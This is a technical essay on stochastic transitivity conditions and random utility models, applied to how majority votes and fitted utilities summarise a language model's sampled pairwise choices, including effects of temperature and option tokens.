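# Stochastic transitivity in sampled language-model choices: what majority voting and fitted utilities recover

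## Background: repeated answers, choice probabilities and rankings

Stochastic transitivity is a family of conditions on a chooser whose answers vary. The conditions concern how often the chooser picks one option over another, and whether those frequencies fit together into a consistent order. Psychologists developed the idea to study people, who often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Large language models can also give different answers when asked the same question twice.

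In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models, most of them now old, to choose between outcomes that included "You receive a horse" and "You receive a kayak". Each prompt described two outcomes, and the model had to reply "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. The researchers usually ran each prompt ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. If a model had to choose between the horse and the kayak 100 times, it might pick the horse 60 times and the kayak 40 times.

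A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software then draws one of them.

Each of the 100 answers is a *sample*, drawn from the model in a fresh context that contains none of its earlier answers. The *choice probability*, written p(x,y), is the probability that one sample picks x when the prompt offers x and y under a fixed procedure. The procedure includes the wording, the order of the options and the software settings. Since the model has to pick one of the two, p(y,x) is 1 − p(x,y). The 60 picks out of 100 only estimate the choice probability, which might be 55% or 65%.

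The *majority relation* ranks x above y when p(x,y) exceeds one half. The *sample majority* is the ranking of a pair based on a finite run of answers, and here it puts the horse above the kayak. Both ignore the size of the margin, so a 51 to 49 split gives the same ranking as a 99 to 1 split.

### When pairwise verdicts make a ranking

With two options, a majority always gives a ranking unless there is an exact tie. With three or more, pairwise majorities may not give a ranking even when there are no ties. Three options compared pairwise make a *triad*, which has three verdicts: x against y, y against z, and x against z. Leaving ties aside, each verdict can go two ways, so there are eight possible patterns.

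Six of the eight patterns are rankings, in which one option beats both others, one beats just one other, and one beats neither. The other two are *cycles*, in which every option wins once and loses once. Either x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, or all three results are reversed. A cycle has no top or bottom option, so its options can't be ranked.

*Transitivity* rules out cycles by requiring that if x ranks above y and y ranks above z, then x ranks above z. If a relation is transitive and complete, meaning that it compares every pair of options, we can assign each option a number so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. This assignment is called a *utility function*. At this stage only the order of the numbers matters. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking horse, kayak, ten dollars, and so do 900, 2 and 1.

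No assignment of utilities can represent a cycle in which x is preferred to y, y to z, and z to x, because the utility of x would have to be greater than itself.

However many options there are, a complete set of majorities without ties is a ranking exactly when none of its triads is a cycle. Suppose four options form a cycle, with w beating x, x beating y, y beating z and z beating w. Either y beats w, so that w, x and y form a cycle, or w beats y, so that w, y and z do. The same argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three. The number of triads to check rises from 35 for seven options to 19,600 for fifty.

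Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give a higher-stakes example in which a language model helps to select a military target. The targets differ only in their collateral damage. Striking the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking the second would destroy an ally's tanks, and striking the third would destroy a religious site. If the model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, it may give a respectable justification for each judgment, but no scale of wrongness could have produced all three.

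That example is invented, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports a real one from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, the model selected a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly selected the old woman over the athlete.

### Why transitivity does not apply directly

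Transitivity is defined for fixed preferences, where x either ranks above y or does not. The record of 100 answers contains both "horse over kayak" and "kayak over horse", and no ranking agrees with both. Wasson and colleagues hold that variability alone, whether in a person or in a language model, does not show that the chooser is irrational. Applying the axiom literally would classify every chooser who ever gives two different answers to one question as irrational, a conclusion few people would want.

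Counting cycles in single answers also does little to distinguish a chooser whose majority choices form a consistent ranking from one with no preferences. Suppose p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both 60% and p(x,z) is 70%, so the majority choices rank x first, y second and z third. If we draw one sample for each pair, the three answers form a cycle in one direction with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 and in the other with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 22% in total. A chooser who flips a fair coin every time produces a cycle in 25% of cases.

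Someone who flips a fair coin to choose between each pair of three alternatives avoids a cycle three times out of four, so a low number of cycles doesn't prove settled preferences. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) showed more generally that various random procedures for choosing among three alternatives yield transitive results fairly often. "Almost" transitive choices therefore need not come from a fixed transitive preference with occasional mistakes.

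### How psychology met the problem

Psychologists studied variable answers long before language models existed. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered an observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times and does not always judge the same one to be better. He proposed that each specimen produces an inner reaction whose strength fluctuates, and that the observer chooses the specimen that produces the stronger reaction at the time. The further apart the specimens' typical reactions are, the more consistently the observer chooses the same one, so the proportion of times each is chosen can be used to estimate the distance between them on a scale. In the simplest version of his theory, where every reaction fluctuates by the same amount, two specimens are about 0.36 standard deviations apart if one is chosen 60% of the time.

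This picture implies that a majority reveals the direction of a difference. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931), Thurstone states explicitly that if one specimen is slightly better than another, the better one will get a slight majority in repeated comparisons.

R. Duncan Luce reached a similar result by a different method in 1959. He started from an axiom about how choices from a large set relate to choices from its subsets, and derived a rule that gives each option a fixed positive weight. When two options are compared, the probability of choosing one is its weight divided by the sum of both weights. A 60% choice probability therefore means the weights are in the ratio 3 to 2. If p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both 60%, the weights of x and z are in the ratio 9 to 4, so p(x,z) must be about 69%.

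In both theories each option has one central number, and the option with the higher number is chosen in the majority of trials, so majority cycles cannot occur. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) looked for people whose choices did form such cycles.

Tversky first had to say what a preference is when answers vary. He defined x as preferred to y when the person chooses x more than half the time, which is the majority relation under another name. He then required this relation to be transitive, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity, the mildest of three that differ in strength. To break it he built five gambles:

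| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the payoff as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to overlook the small difference in the chance of winning between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger payoff, preferring a to b, b to c, and so on down the list. The difference in the chance of winning between a and e is hard to miss, so he expected them to choose e over a.

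He tried this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and selected the eight whose first answers tended in the direction he expected. Each of the eight then chose 20 times between every pair over five weekly sessions. He mixed in unrelated gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember. A language model that answers in a fresh context doesn't need this precaution. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction he had predicted. The first participant chose a over c 14 times out of 20, c over e 12 times, and e over a 17 times.

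In an interview afterwards, one participant described roughly this rule. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said he did not think so but was not sure. A second experiment, which used hypothetical college applicants instead of gambles, also produced more cycles than a transitive chooser should, and none of its participants had noticed the cycles in their own choices.

The figure of six out of eight does not estimate how common cycles are, because Tversky designed the gambles to produce them and picked participants who seemed likely to show them. Five of the six violations were significant by Tversky's own test, but Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a corrected test and found that only one was.

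*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates a deeper objection with a story about a doctoral student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. Over 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Her majority choices form a cycle, with a two-thirds majority on every pair.

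She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer meeting place. From nearest to farthest, the order is alumni center, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni center on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni center, library on Fridays. Every choice follows that day's ranking, so the cycle appears only when the student pools the days.

So a majority cycle does not prove that any individual answer came from intransitive preferences. This matters for language models because their answers alone don't show whether each one followed a ranking, or whether that ranking was the same every time.

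### Two users, two questions

How much this matters depends on how the answers are used. Some users build systems that act on the majority vote. Wasson and colleagues list criminal justice, hiring, law, medicine and national security among the fields where language models already serve as decision aids. A hiring tool might compare applicants two at a time, take the majority of several samples, and send the winner on to the next comparison. If the majorities over three applicants form a cycle, the last applicant to enter wins. For example, if x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, then starting with x and y leads to z, starting with y and z leads to x, and starting with x and z leads to y. Tversky pointed out this dependence on order in selecting applicants, along with the better-known "money pump", in which someone who pays a little for each step around a cycle ends up with the original option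 and less money.

This builder's tool must take a majority vote over enough samples to find out whether the majority choices form a ranking, and it works only if they do. The builder does not need a theory of what goes on inside the model. An ordinary chatbot user receives only one sample, as Chawla and colleagues stress, so with a 60% choice probability about two users in five get the minority answer.

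The other kind of user wants to report what a model values. The leading example is Mazeika and colleagues, who estimated a utility for each outcome from the pattern of choices and concluded that value systems had emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". The later *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities to a median of roughly 9,100 forced choices for each combination of model and topic, and examines a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour.

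A ranking is not enough to show that a language model values one outcome above another. A fitting procedure returns a number for every option whatever the data look like, even if the choices contain cycles, so the existence of the numbers proves very little. Thurstone called his own psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and left open whether it had any physical reality. The claim about a language model's values needs more than he was willing to assert about his observers.

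The builder therefore needs to know whether the majority relation is a ranking, while the reporter needs to know whether a fitted utility describes the system that produced the choices. The first does not establish the second, since an adviser with a slightly different timetable could follow three different rankings and still produce majorities that form a single ranking.

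## Which conditions on choice probabilities guarantee a ranking

Majority votes over pairs form a consistent ranking exactly when the underlying choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. Psychologists and economists also use two stricter conditions, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity. A ranking requires neither, but each of the common utility models implies one or the other, so choices that violate the condition a model implies are evidence against that model. These conditions apply to the true choice probabilities, which a finite sample of answers only estimates.

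Suppose a language model picks the horse over the kayak with probability 0.6, and the kayak over ten dollars with probability 0.8. Each condition sets a minimum for the probability that it picks the horse over ten dollars:

- weak: at least 0.5
- moderate: at least 0.6, the smaller of the two given probabilities
- strong: at least 0.8, the larger of the two

The conditions apply whenever p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least one half, and they must hold for every three options, however we label them. Strong implies moderate and moderate implies weak, because the larger of the two probabilities is at least as big as the smaller, and the smaller is at least one half. The reverse implications do not hold. If the model picks the horse over ten dollars with probability 0.7, its choices satisfy the moderate condition but not the strong one, and at 0.55 they satisfy only the weak one.

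How often random choice probabilities satisfy each condition shows how demanding it is. If the three probabilities for a triad are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the weak condition holds 75% of the time, because six of the eight equally likely majority patterns are rankings. Within a ranking, the probability that the top option beats the bottom one is equally likely to be the largest, the middle or the smallest of the three. The strong condition requires it to be the largest, so it holds 25% of the time. The moderate condition requires only that it not be the smallest, so it holds 50% of the time.

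The gap between weak and moderate grows quickly with more options. He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, counted the ways to order all the pairs from the most lopsided to the closest. With three options, the moderate condition allows two thirds of the arrangements that the weak one allows. With five options it allows fewer than one in 17. (Their version is slightly stricter, since p(x,z) must exceed the smaller probability unless all three are equal, but no finite set of answers could reveal the difference.)

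### Why the weak condition is exactly enough

We call x "at least level with" y when p(x,y) is at least one half. Since p(x,y) and p(y,x) add to one, at least one of them reaches one half, so this relation compares every pair. The weak condition is that this relation is transitive, meaning that if x is at least level with y, and y with z, then x is at least level with z. A complete and transitive relation is a ranking that may contain ties, so the weak condition guarantees a ranking.

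For the converse, suppose the majorities form a ranking, with exact ties sharing a rank. If p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least one half, then x ranks no lower than y, and y ranks no lower than z. So x ranks no lower than z, and p(x,z) is at least one half.

A simple count recovers the ranking. Each option gets one point for every option it beats or ties, including itself. If x beats or ties y, then x also beats or ties everything that y does, so x has at least as many points. If x beats y, then x has more points, because it gets a point for tying itself and y gets none against x. Wasson and colleagues use a count of this kind, known as a Copeland score, to derive rankings from their choice probabilities.

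Ties can rule out a ranking even when there is no cycle. If p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both exactly 0.5 and p(x,z) is 0.6, then x is level with y and y is level with z, but x is above z. The weak condition correctly fails here, because p(z,y) and p(y,x) are both 0.5, so p(z,x) would have to be at least 0.5, and it is 0.4. True choice probabilities are rarely exactly 0.5, but small samples often split evenly. For example, ten flips of a fair coin come out five and five about a quarter of the time.

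The weak condition doesn't depend on the size of the margins, so probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.51 satisfy it. He and Natenzon consider it too permissive as a description of how anyone chooses. Such probabilities are acceptable to the builder from the previous section, who only wants the votes to form a ranking, but not to someone who wants to fit a utility to them, because the usual models can't produce them.

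### Models with one score per option

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each option a fixed score s and sets

p(x,y) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(y) − s(x))).

This is Luce's rule in different notation, with exp(s) as the weight of an option with score s. Thurstone's model with equal variances replaces the logistic curve with the normal one. In both models, the choice probability depends only on the difference between the two options' scores and rises with it.

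Choice probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if p(x,y) increases with the score gap s(x) − s(y). Suppose p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least one half. Then s(x) ≥ s(y) ≥ s(z), so the gap between x and z is the sum of two nonnegative gaps and is at least as large as either. Since a larger gap means a larger choice probability, p(x,z) is at least as large as both p(x,y) and p(y,z). The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the curve relating gaps to probabilities, and it applies to any model that adds independent, identically distributed noise to fixed scores.

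These models also require much more than the strong condition. When p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both 0.6, the strong condition allows any p(x,z) from 0.6 to 1, while both models fix it at about 0.69. Luce showed that Bradley-Terry is equivalent to requiring that, if we draw one sample per pair, a cycle in one direction is as likely as a cycle in the other.

Choices can satisfy the strong condition and still fit no model based on score differences. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars. A buyer chooses car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 over car 4 every time. If these probabilities came from score differences, the gap between cars 1 and 2 would be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4, so the gap between cars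 1 and 3 would also be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4. The buyer would then choose car 1 over car 3 at least as often as car 2 over car 4, but the actual probabilities are 7/8 and 1.

The cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and the buyer follows an ordinary rule. If one car travels at least 10 kilometres per litre more than the other, the buyer always takes it, and otherwise the buyer decides mostly by comfort. A single score for each car can't represent both fuel economy and comfort in this rule. Shah and colleagues proved that, for four or more options, some sets of choice probabilities satisfy the strong condition and still lie far from every score-difference model.

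### Options that differ in how noisy they are

Mazeika and colleagues did not use the equal-variance model. In their version of Thurstone's theory, each outcome has its own mean utility μ and its own standard deviation σ. Every comparison involves an independent normal draw for each outcome, and the higher draw wins. This gives

p(x,y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. How they estimate the means and variances is a matter for a later section. What matters here is that the strong condition no longer follows.

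Choices among three options with means 1, 0.8 and 0 and standard deviations 0.1, 0.1 and 2 satisfy the moderate condition but not the strong one. The model chooses the first option over the second with probability 0.92, because their means differ by 0.2 and both vary little. The third varies so much that it often exceeds both others, so the model chooses the second over the third with probability only 0.66, and the first over the third with probability 0.69. The strong condition requires this last probability to be at least 0.92, while the moderate condition requires at least 0.66.

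They always will. Write d(x,y) for the square root in the formula, which is the standard deviation of the difference between two draws. Then d behaves like a distance, in that going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly:

d(x,z)² = σ(x)² + σ(z)² ≤ d(x,y)² + d(y,z)² ≤ (d(x,y) + d(y,z))².

Now suppose p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least one half, and let r be the smaller of the two ratios (μ(x) − μ(y))/d(x,y) and (μ(y) − μ(z))/d(y,z). Neither ratio is negative. The two mean differences are at least r·d(x,y) and r·d(y,z), so

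μ(x) − μ(z) ≥ r·(d(x,y) + d(y,z)) ≥ r·d(x,z).

Dividing by d(x,z) shows that the ratio for x against z is at least r, so p(x,z) is at least the smaller of the two given probabilities. The psychologist Henry Halff published a similar proof in 1976.

Halff's proof uses only the fact that d is a distance, so it covers a much larger family, which he called moderate utility models. In these models, p(x,y) is an increasing function of the utility difference u(x) − u(y) divided by some distance between the two options. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon proved the converse, that every finite set of choice probabilities satisfying their slightly stricter version of the moderate condition comes from such a model. If the distance need not satisfy the triangle inequality, the same formula covers exactly the choice probabilities that satisfy the weak condition.

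The distance measures how hard two options are to compare. In an example that goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell, and the child immediately prefers it to the first. The strong condition then requires the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, which few people would expect. The moderate condition requires only that the child choose it at least half the time.

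Real choices follow this pattern too. He and Natenzon cite an experiment in which Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. The inmates recognised a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time when the smaller one had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when a smaller one of the same area had a different shape. He and Natenzon also cite female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. They chose call B over call A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in 69%, which satisfies the moderate condition but not the strong one.

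The evidence is mixed on how often the strong condition fails in general. A 1992 review that He and Natenzon quote found that people violate it frequently, while a 1997 experiment that Shah and colleagues quote found that it usually holds. Differences in the options tested probably explain part of the disagreement, since the known violations tend to involve two options that are easy to compare and a third that is unlike either. A list of outcomes for a language model can easily contain three such options, for example two sums of money and a change in the law.

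### Mixtures of orderings

The models so far give each option one central utility, and most choices between two options go to the one with the higher utility. A mixture of orderings does not assign these utilities. For each question, the chooser draws a complete ranking at random from a fixed set and answers from it without error.

This can produce a majority cycle. If the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB (best to worst) are equally likely, A is above B in two of the three, B is above C in two, and C is above A in two, so the two-thirds majorities form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this in 1785 for three voters instead of three moods of one chooser. The previous section's example of the adviser who ranked her meeting places by distance has the same structure, with days of the week in place of moods.

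Mixtures do obey a different rule, the triangle condition:

p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1.

A single ranking can make at most two of the statements "x is above y", "y is above z" and "z is above x" true. In any mixture of rankings, their probabilities therefore add up to at most 2. Since p(z,x) is 1 − p(x,z), this gives the triangle condition.

This condition is easiest to use as a minimum: p(x,z) must be at least p(x,y) + p(y,z) − 1. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser who chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices form a ranking. But if he too followed some ranking on every occasion, the last figure would have to be at least 90% + 90% − 100% = 80%. So no set of rankings can explain his choices, though one can explain those of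 the first adviser, whose majority choices form a cycle.

Majority votes can give a clear ranking even when no mixture of rankings could produce the choice probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are 0.95 for A over B, 0.95 for B over C and 0.52 for A over C. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but any mixture of rankings that produced the two 0.95s would choose A over C at least 90% of the time.

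The weak condition and the triangle condition are therefore independent of each other, and choices can satisfy either, both or neither:

| p(x,y) | p(y,z) | p(x,z) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.52 | yes | no | no | no |
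| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | no | no | no | yes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | no | no | no | no |

The fifth row is a cycle in which each option beats the next 60% of the time. A mixture can produce it by using Condorcet's three rankings 60% of the time and a completely random ranking otherwise. No mixture can produce the cycle in the last row, because all three of its majorities exceed two thirds.

With up to five options, some mixture of orderings produces the choice probabilities if and only if every triad satisfies the triangle condition. The condition is still necessary with six or more options, but no longer sufficient. Wasson and colleagues compared seven moral principles, so they had to check the 21 choice probabilities directly against the 5,040 possible orderings.

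The same boundary appears in the relation between mixtures and moderate utility. The moderate condition implies the triangle condition, because it makes p(x,z) at least as large as the smaller of p(x,y) and p(y,z). So p(x,y) + p(y,z) - p(x,z) is at most the larger of the two, which can't exceed 1. With up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy the moderate condition could therefore also come from a mixture.

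He and Natenzon give an example with six options in which the choices satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity but no mixture of rankings can produce them. Options 1 and 2 always beat option 3, option 4 always beats options 5 and 6, option 2 always beats option 5, and option 1 always beats option 6. Most of the remaining pairs are close. Any ranking consistent with these certain choices that has 3 above 4 must also have 1 above 5 and 2 above 6. Any that has 6 above 2 must have 1 above 5, because 1 is above 6 and 2 is above 5. So no ranking in the mixture can contain more than one of "3 above 4", "5 above 1" and "6 above 2", and their probabilities can add up to at most 1. In one version of the example they are 0.52, 0.44 and 0.44, which add up to 1.40.

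### What a majority cycle says about preferences

For decades, researchers treated a violation of the weak condition as evidence that people have intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 studies published after 1985 that credited Tversky with demonstrating violations of transitivity or rational choice. They argue that inferring intransitive preferences from such a violation depends on an assumption about why answers vary.

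If a person has one fixed ranking and makes mistakes, but gets each pair right more than half the time, the majority choices reproduce the ranking. A majority cycle therefore rules out a single fixed ranking with mistakes of this kind, but not a ranking that changes between answers, as the adviser's did. Regenwetter and colleagues also find it unattractive to explain varying choices as mistakes. People often choose one option close to half the time, which would mean that they get the question wrong nearly half the time.

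They proposed testing the mixture of orderings directly. In Tversky's data, six of the eight participants had choice proportions that no mixture could match exactly, but the mismatch was larger than sampling error could explain for only one of them. The first participant's choices among gambles a, c and e give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is over the limit of 1. But with 20 answers per pair, a mixture could still produce results like his by chance.

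They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not selected in advance. It used Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, a second set in which every gamble had the same expected value, and a third with prizes such as movie rentals and paperback books. One student significantly violated the mixture model on both sets of cash gambles, and no one did on the third set.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for intransitivity was weak and that the weak condition was a poor test of it, but he pointed out that the triangle condition has a similar flaw. Suppose someone compares each pair of A, B and C in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and in the other 34 she reverses all three preferences. Every round is a cycle, but the pooled proportions preferring A to B, B to C, and A to C are 0.66, 0.66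 and 0.34, which satisfy the triangle condition. Someone who rotated through Condorcet's three rankings would produce nearly the same proportions without ever being intransitive.

So satisfying the triangle condition shows only that a mixture of rankings could have produced the choices. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledged that some mixture of intransitive preferences might account for their data.

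Birnbaum recommended looking at the whole pattern of answers in each round instead of the pooled proportions. In his preferred model, a person has fixed true preferences within a round, transitive or not, and makes random errors when answering. The error rate can be estimated by asking the same question twice in a round. If the error rate is e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so reversals 18% of the time imply errors 10% of the time. The mixture model doesn't allow for errors, and Birnbaum thought this made it too easy to reject in some cases. For example, a few people will choose a gamble that is worse in every respect, presumably by mistake.

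He also questioned whether people's answers are independent, as the test of the mixture model assumes. Of the 18 students, 15 answered more similarly in rounds close together than in rounds far apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected that the statistical tests of independence in his later work had unknown false-alarm rates and did not give the same result when repeated on the same participant.

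The dispute is different for a language model because samples drawn from fresh contexts under a fixed procedure are independent by construction, with no drift or memory. The samples also have no natural grouping into rounds, since nothing connects the answer about A and B in one context to the answer about B and C in another. A researcher could group the answers arbitrarily, and the resulting patterns would contain no information beyond the choice probabilities.

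For one of Birnbaum's invented data sets, a mixture of four transitive rankings makes exactly the same predictions as a single cyclic preference with error rates of 21%, 41% and 41%, provided the answers are independent. Collecting more samples could not distinguish the two. A researcher could put all three questions into one context to see which answers occur together, but the language model's earlier answers would then be part of its input, making this a different procedure with different choice probabilities.

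### Three meanings of "random utility model"

Papers on language models often describe their findings as support for, or evidence against, a "random utility model". The term has at least three meanings, and they imply different conditions:

| Work | Meaning of "random utility model" | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues | fixed scores plus independent noise with the same distribution for every option | strong condition |
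| Mazeika and colleagues | independent normal utilities, with a separate variance for each option | moderate condition, but not strong |
| Wasson and colleagues | any mixture of orderings (the "general" random utility model) | triangle condition, but not even weak |

Each class in the table contains the one above it, apart from differences in the shape of the noise. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses "random utility" more narrowly still, treating the independence of irrelevant alternatives as a consequence of it. Under this principle, adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. The principle follows from Luce's rule, but not from Thurstone's model or from mixtures in general.

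*Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) uses a broader definition, common in machine learning, in which each option has its own utility distribution of any shape and the draws are independent. Under this definition, even the weak condition can fail. Suppose A's utility is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. Mazeika and colleagues' model avoids such cycles because normal distributions are symmetric, so the option with the higher mean always wins the majority.

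*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tests language models against weak stochastic transitivity and against the general random utility model, which it calls the "mixture model of transitive preference".

The differences between the conditions affect what a result proves. Thurstone's model satisfies the strong condition when the variances are equal but can violate it when they differ, as the example with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 2 shows. Chawla and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that all random utility models, Thurstone's included, satisfy the strong condition. They count the model of Mazeika and colleagues among these. A violation of the strong condition is evidence against identical noise, but each option could still have a single mean utility and its own variance. A true majority cycle, such as the one reported for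 the athlete, the executive and the old woman, would rule out both possibilities.

Chawla and colleagues propose replacing random utility with a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models in which a coin flip decides some answers. This mixture is still a random utility model, as Wasson and colleagues use the term, because every Bradley-Terry model is a mixture of orderings and a fair coin gives the same choice probabilities as a completely random ranking.

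## Drawing the samples: temperature, reasoning and option order

The probability that the model chooses the horse over the kayak depends on the whole procedure, including whether the model may reason before it answers. Sampling can estimate this probability only for the procedure used.

### Answers of a single token

Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Before each token, the model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides each logit by a setting called the *temperature*, then applies the *softmax* rule, which exponentiates the results and rescales them to add up to one. It then draws one token from the resulting probabilities.

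Suppose the prompt offers the horse as A and the kayak as B and asks for one letter. Write u(A) and u(B) for the two logits and τ for the temperature. If we discard any answer that is neither letter, the rest of the vocabulary cancels, which leaves

p(horse, kayak) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / τ)).

The choice probability is therefore the logistic function of the logit gap divided by the temperature. With a gap of 0.405, the model chooses the horse 60% of the time at temperature 1, 69% at temperature 0.5 and 55% at temperature 2. Temperature scales the gap but can't change its sign, so the horse is the majority choice at every temperature.

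A majority vote over one-token answers is therefore an inefficient way to find out which of two letters is more likely. A single run at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top token, gives the same result. If the model chooses the horse with 60% probability, a vote over 100 samples fails to put the horse ahead about 3% of the time.

If the software provides token probabilities, one run gives the choice probability without repeated sampling. Wasson and colleagues obtained theirs this way, at temperature 1. They labelled the options "1" and "2", and these two tokens averaged at least 98% of the probability in each of the five models. But in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens that were not valid answers.

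The result also depends on each answer being exactly one token. Some models have separate tokens for "B" with and without a space in front, and a researcher has to add their probabilities. If A has one token with a logit of 2 and B has two tokens with logits of 1.5 each, B is more likely at temperature 1 and A is more likely at temperature 0.5.

### Which conditions survive a change of temperature

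Changing the temperature multiplies every logit gap by the same positive number, which preserves the order of the choice probabilities and leaves a probability of one half unchanged. The weak, moderate and strong transitivity conditions depend only on whether one probability is at least as large as another, or at least one half, so if they hold at one temperature, they hold at every temperature. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) makes the same point for any symmetric, strictly increasing curve in place of the logistic one.

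The triangle condition adds and subtracts probabilities, so changing the temperature can change whether it holds. In the earlier example, the total is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.52 = 1.38, which is over the limit of 1. At temperature 2 the three probabilities become about 0.81, 0.81 and 0.51, and the total is still over the limit. At temperature 3 they are about 0.73, 0.73 and 0.51, and the total falls to 0.95. The model's choices now look like a mixture of orderings, even though its logits are the same.

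Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect. A cycle in which each option beats the next 60% of the time satisfies the triangle condition. Halving the temperature raises each majority to 69%, and no mixture can produce a cycle whose three majorities all exceed two thirds.

Leaving exact ties aside, a triad satisfies the triangle condition at every temperature if and only if it satisfies the moderate condition. The moderate condition implies the triangle condition, and changing the temperature does not affect whether it holds. If the moderate condition fails, p(x,z) is the smallest of the three probabilities. As the temperature falls, either p(x,y) and p(y,z) approach 1 faster than p(x,z) does, or p(x,z) falls towards 0. In both cases p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) eventually exceeds 1, which violates the triangle condition.

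Wasson and colleagues' results on whether a model's choices form a ranking hold at any temperature, but their results on mixtures of orderings are for temperature 1 and might change at another setting.

Mazeika and colleagues also used temperature 1 for most of their experiments. When they tried other temperatures on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted mean utilities correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. The formula predicts roughly this result, since temperature mainly rescales the utilities and rescaling doesn't affect a correlation. The result therefore adds little evidence that the utilities are robust.

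### Why softmax does not imply Luce's rule

Softmax has the same form as Luce's rule, with exp(u/τ) as the weight of each option. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also gives it an exact random utility form, which adds independent Gumbel noise, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and picks the highest total. These forms alone do not establish that every language model follows the Bradley-Terry model and so satisfies the strong condition.

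The conclusion holds only within one prompt. The model computes the logits for the letters A and B from the whole text before them, so the logit for the horse's letter can change when the alternative is ten dollars instead of a kayak. Bradley-Terry requires the logit gap between x and z to equal the gap between x and y plus the gap between y and z, but softmax doesn't constrain the gaps across prompts. If x leads y by 1 and y leads z by 1, x could lead z by 2, as Bradley-Terry requires, or trail z by 1. In the second case, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each 73% of the time.

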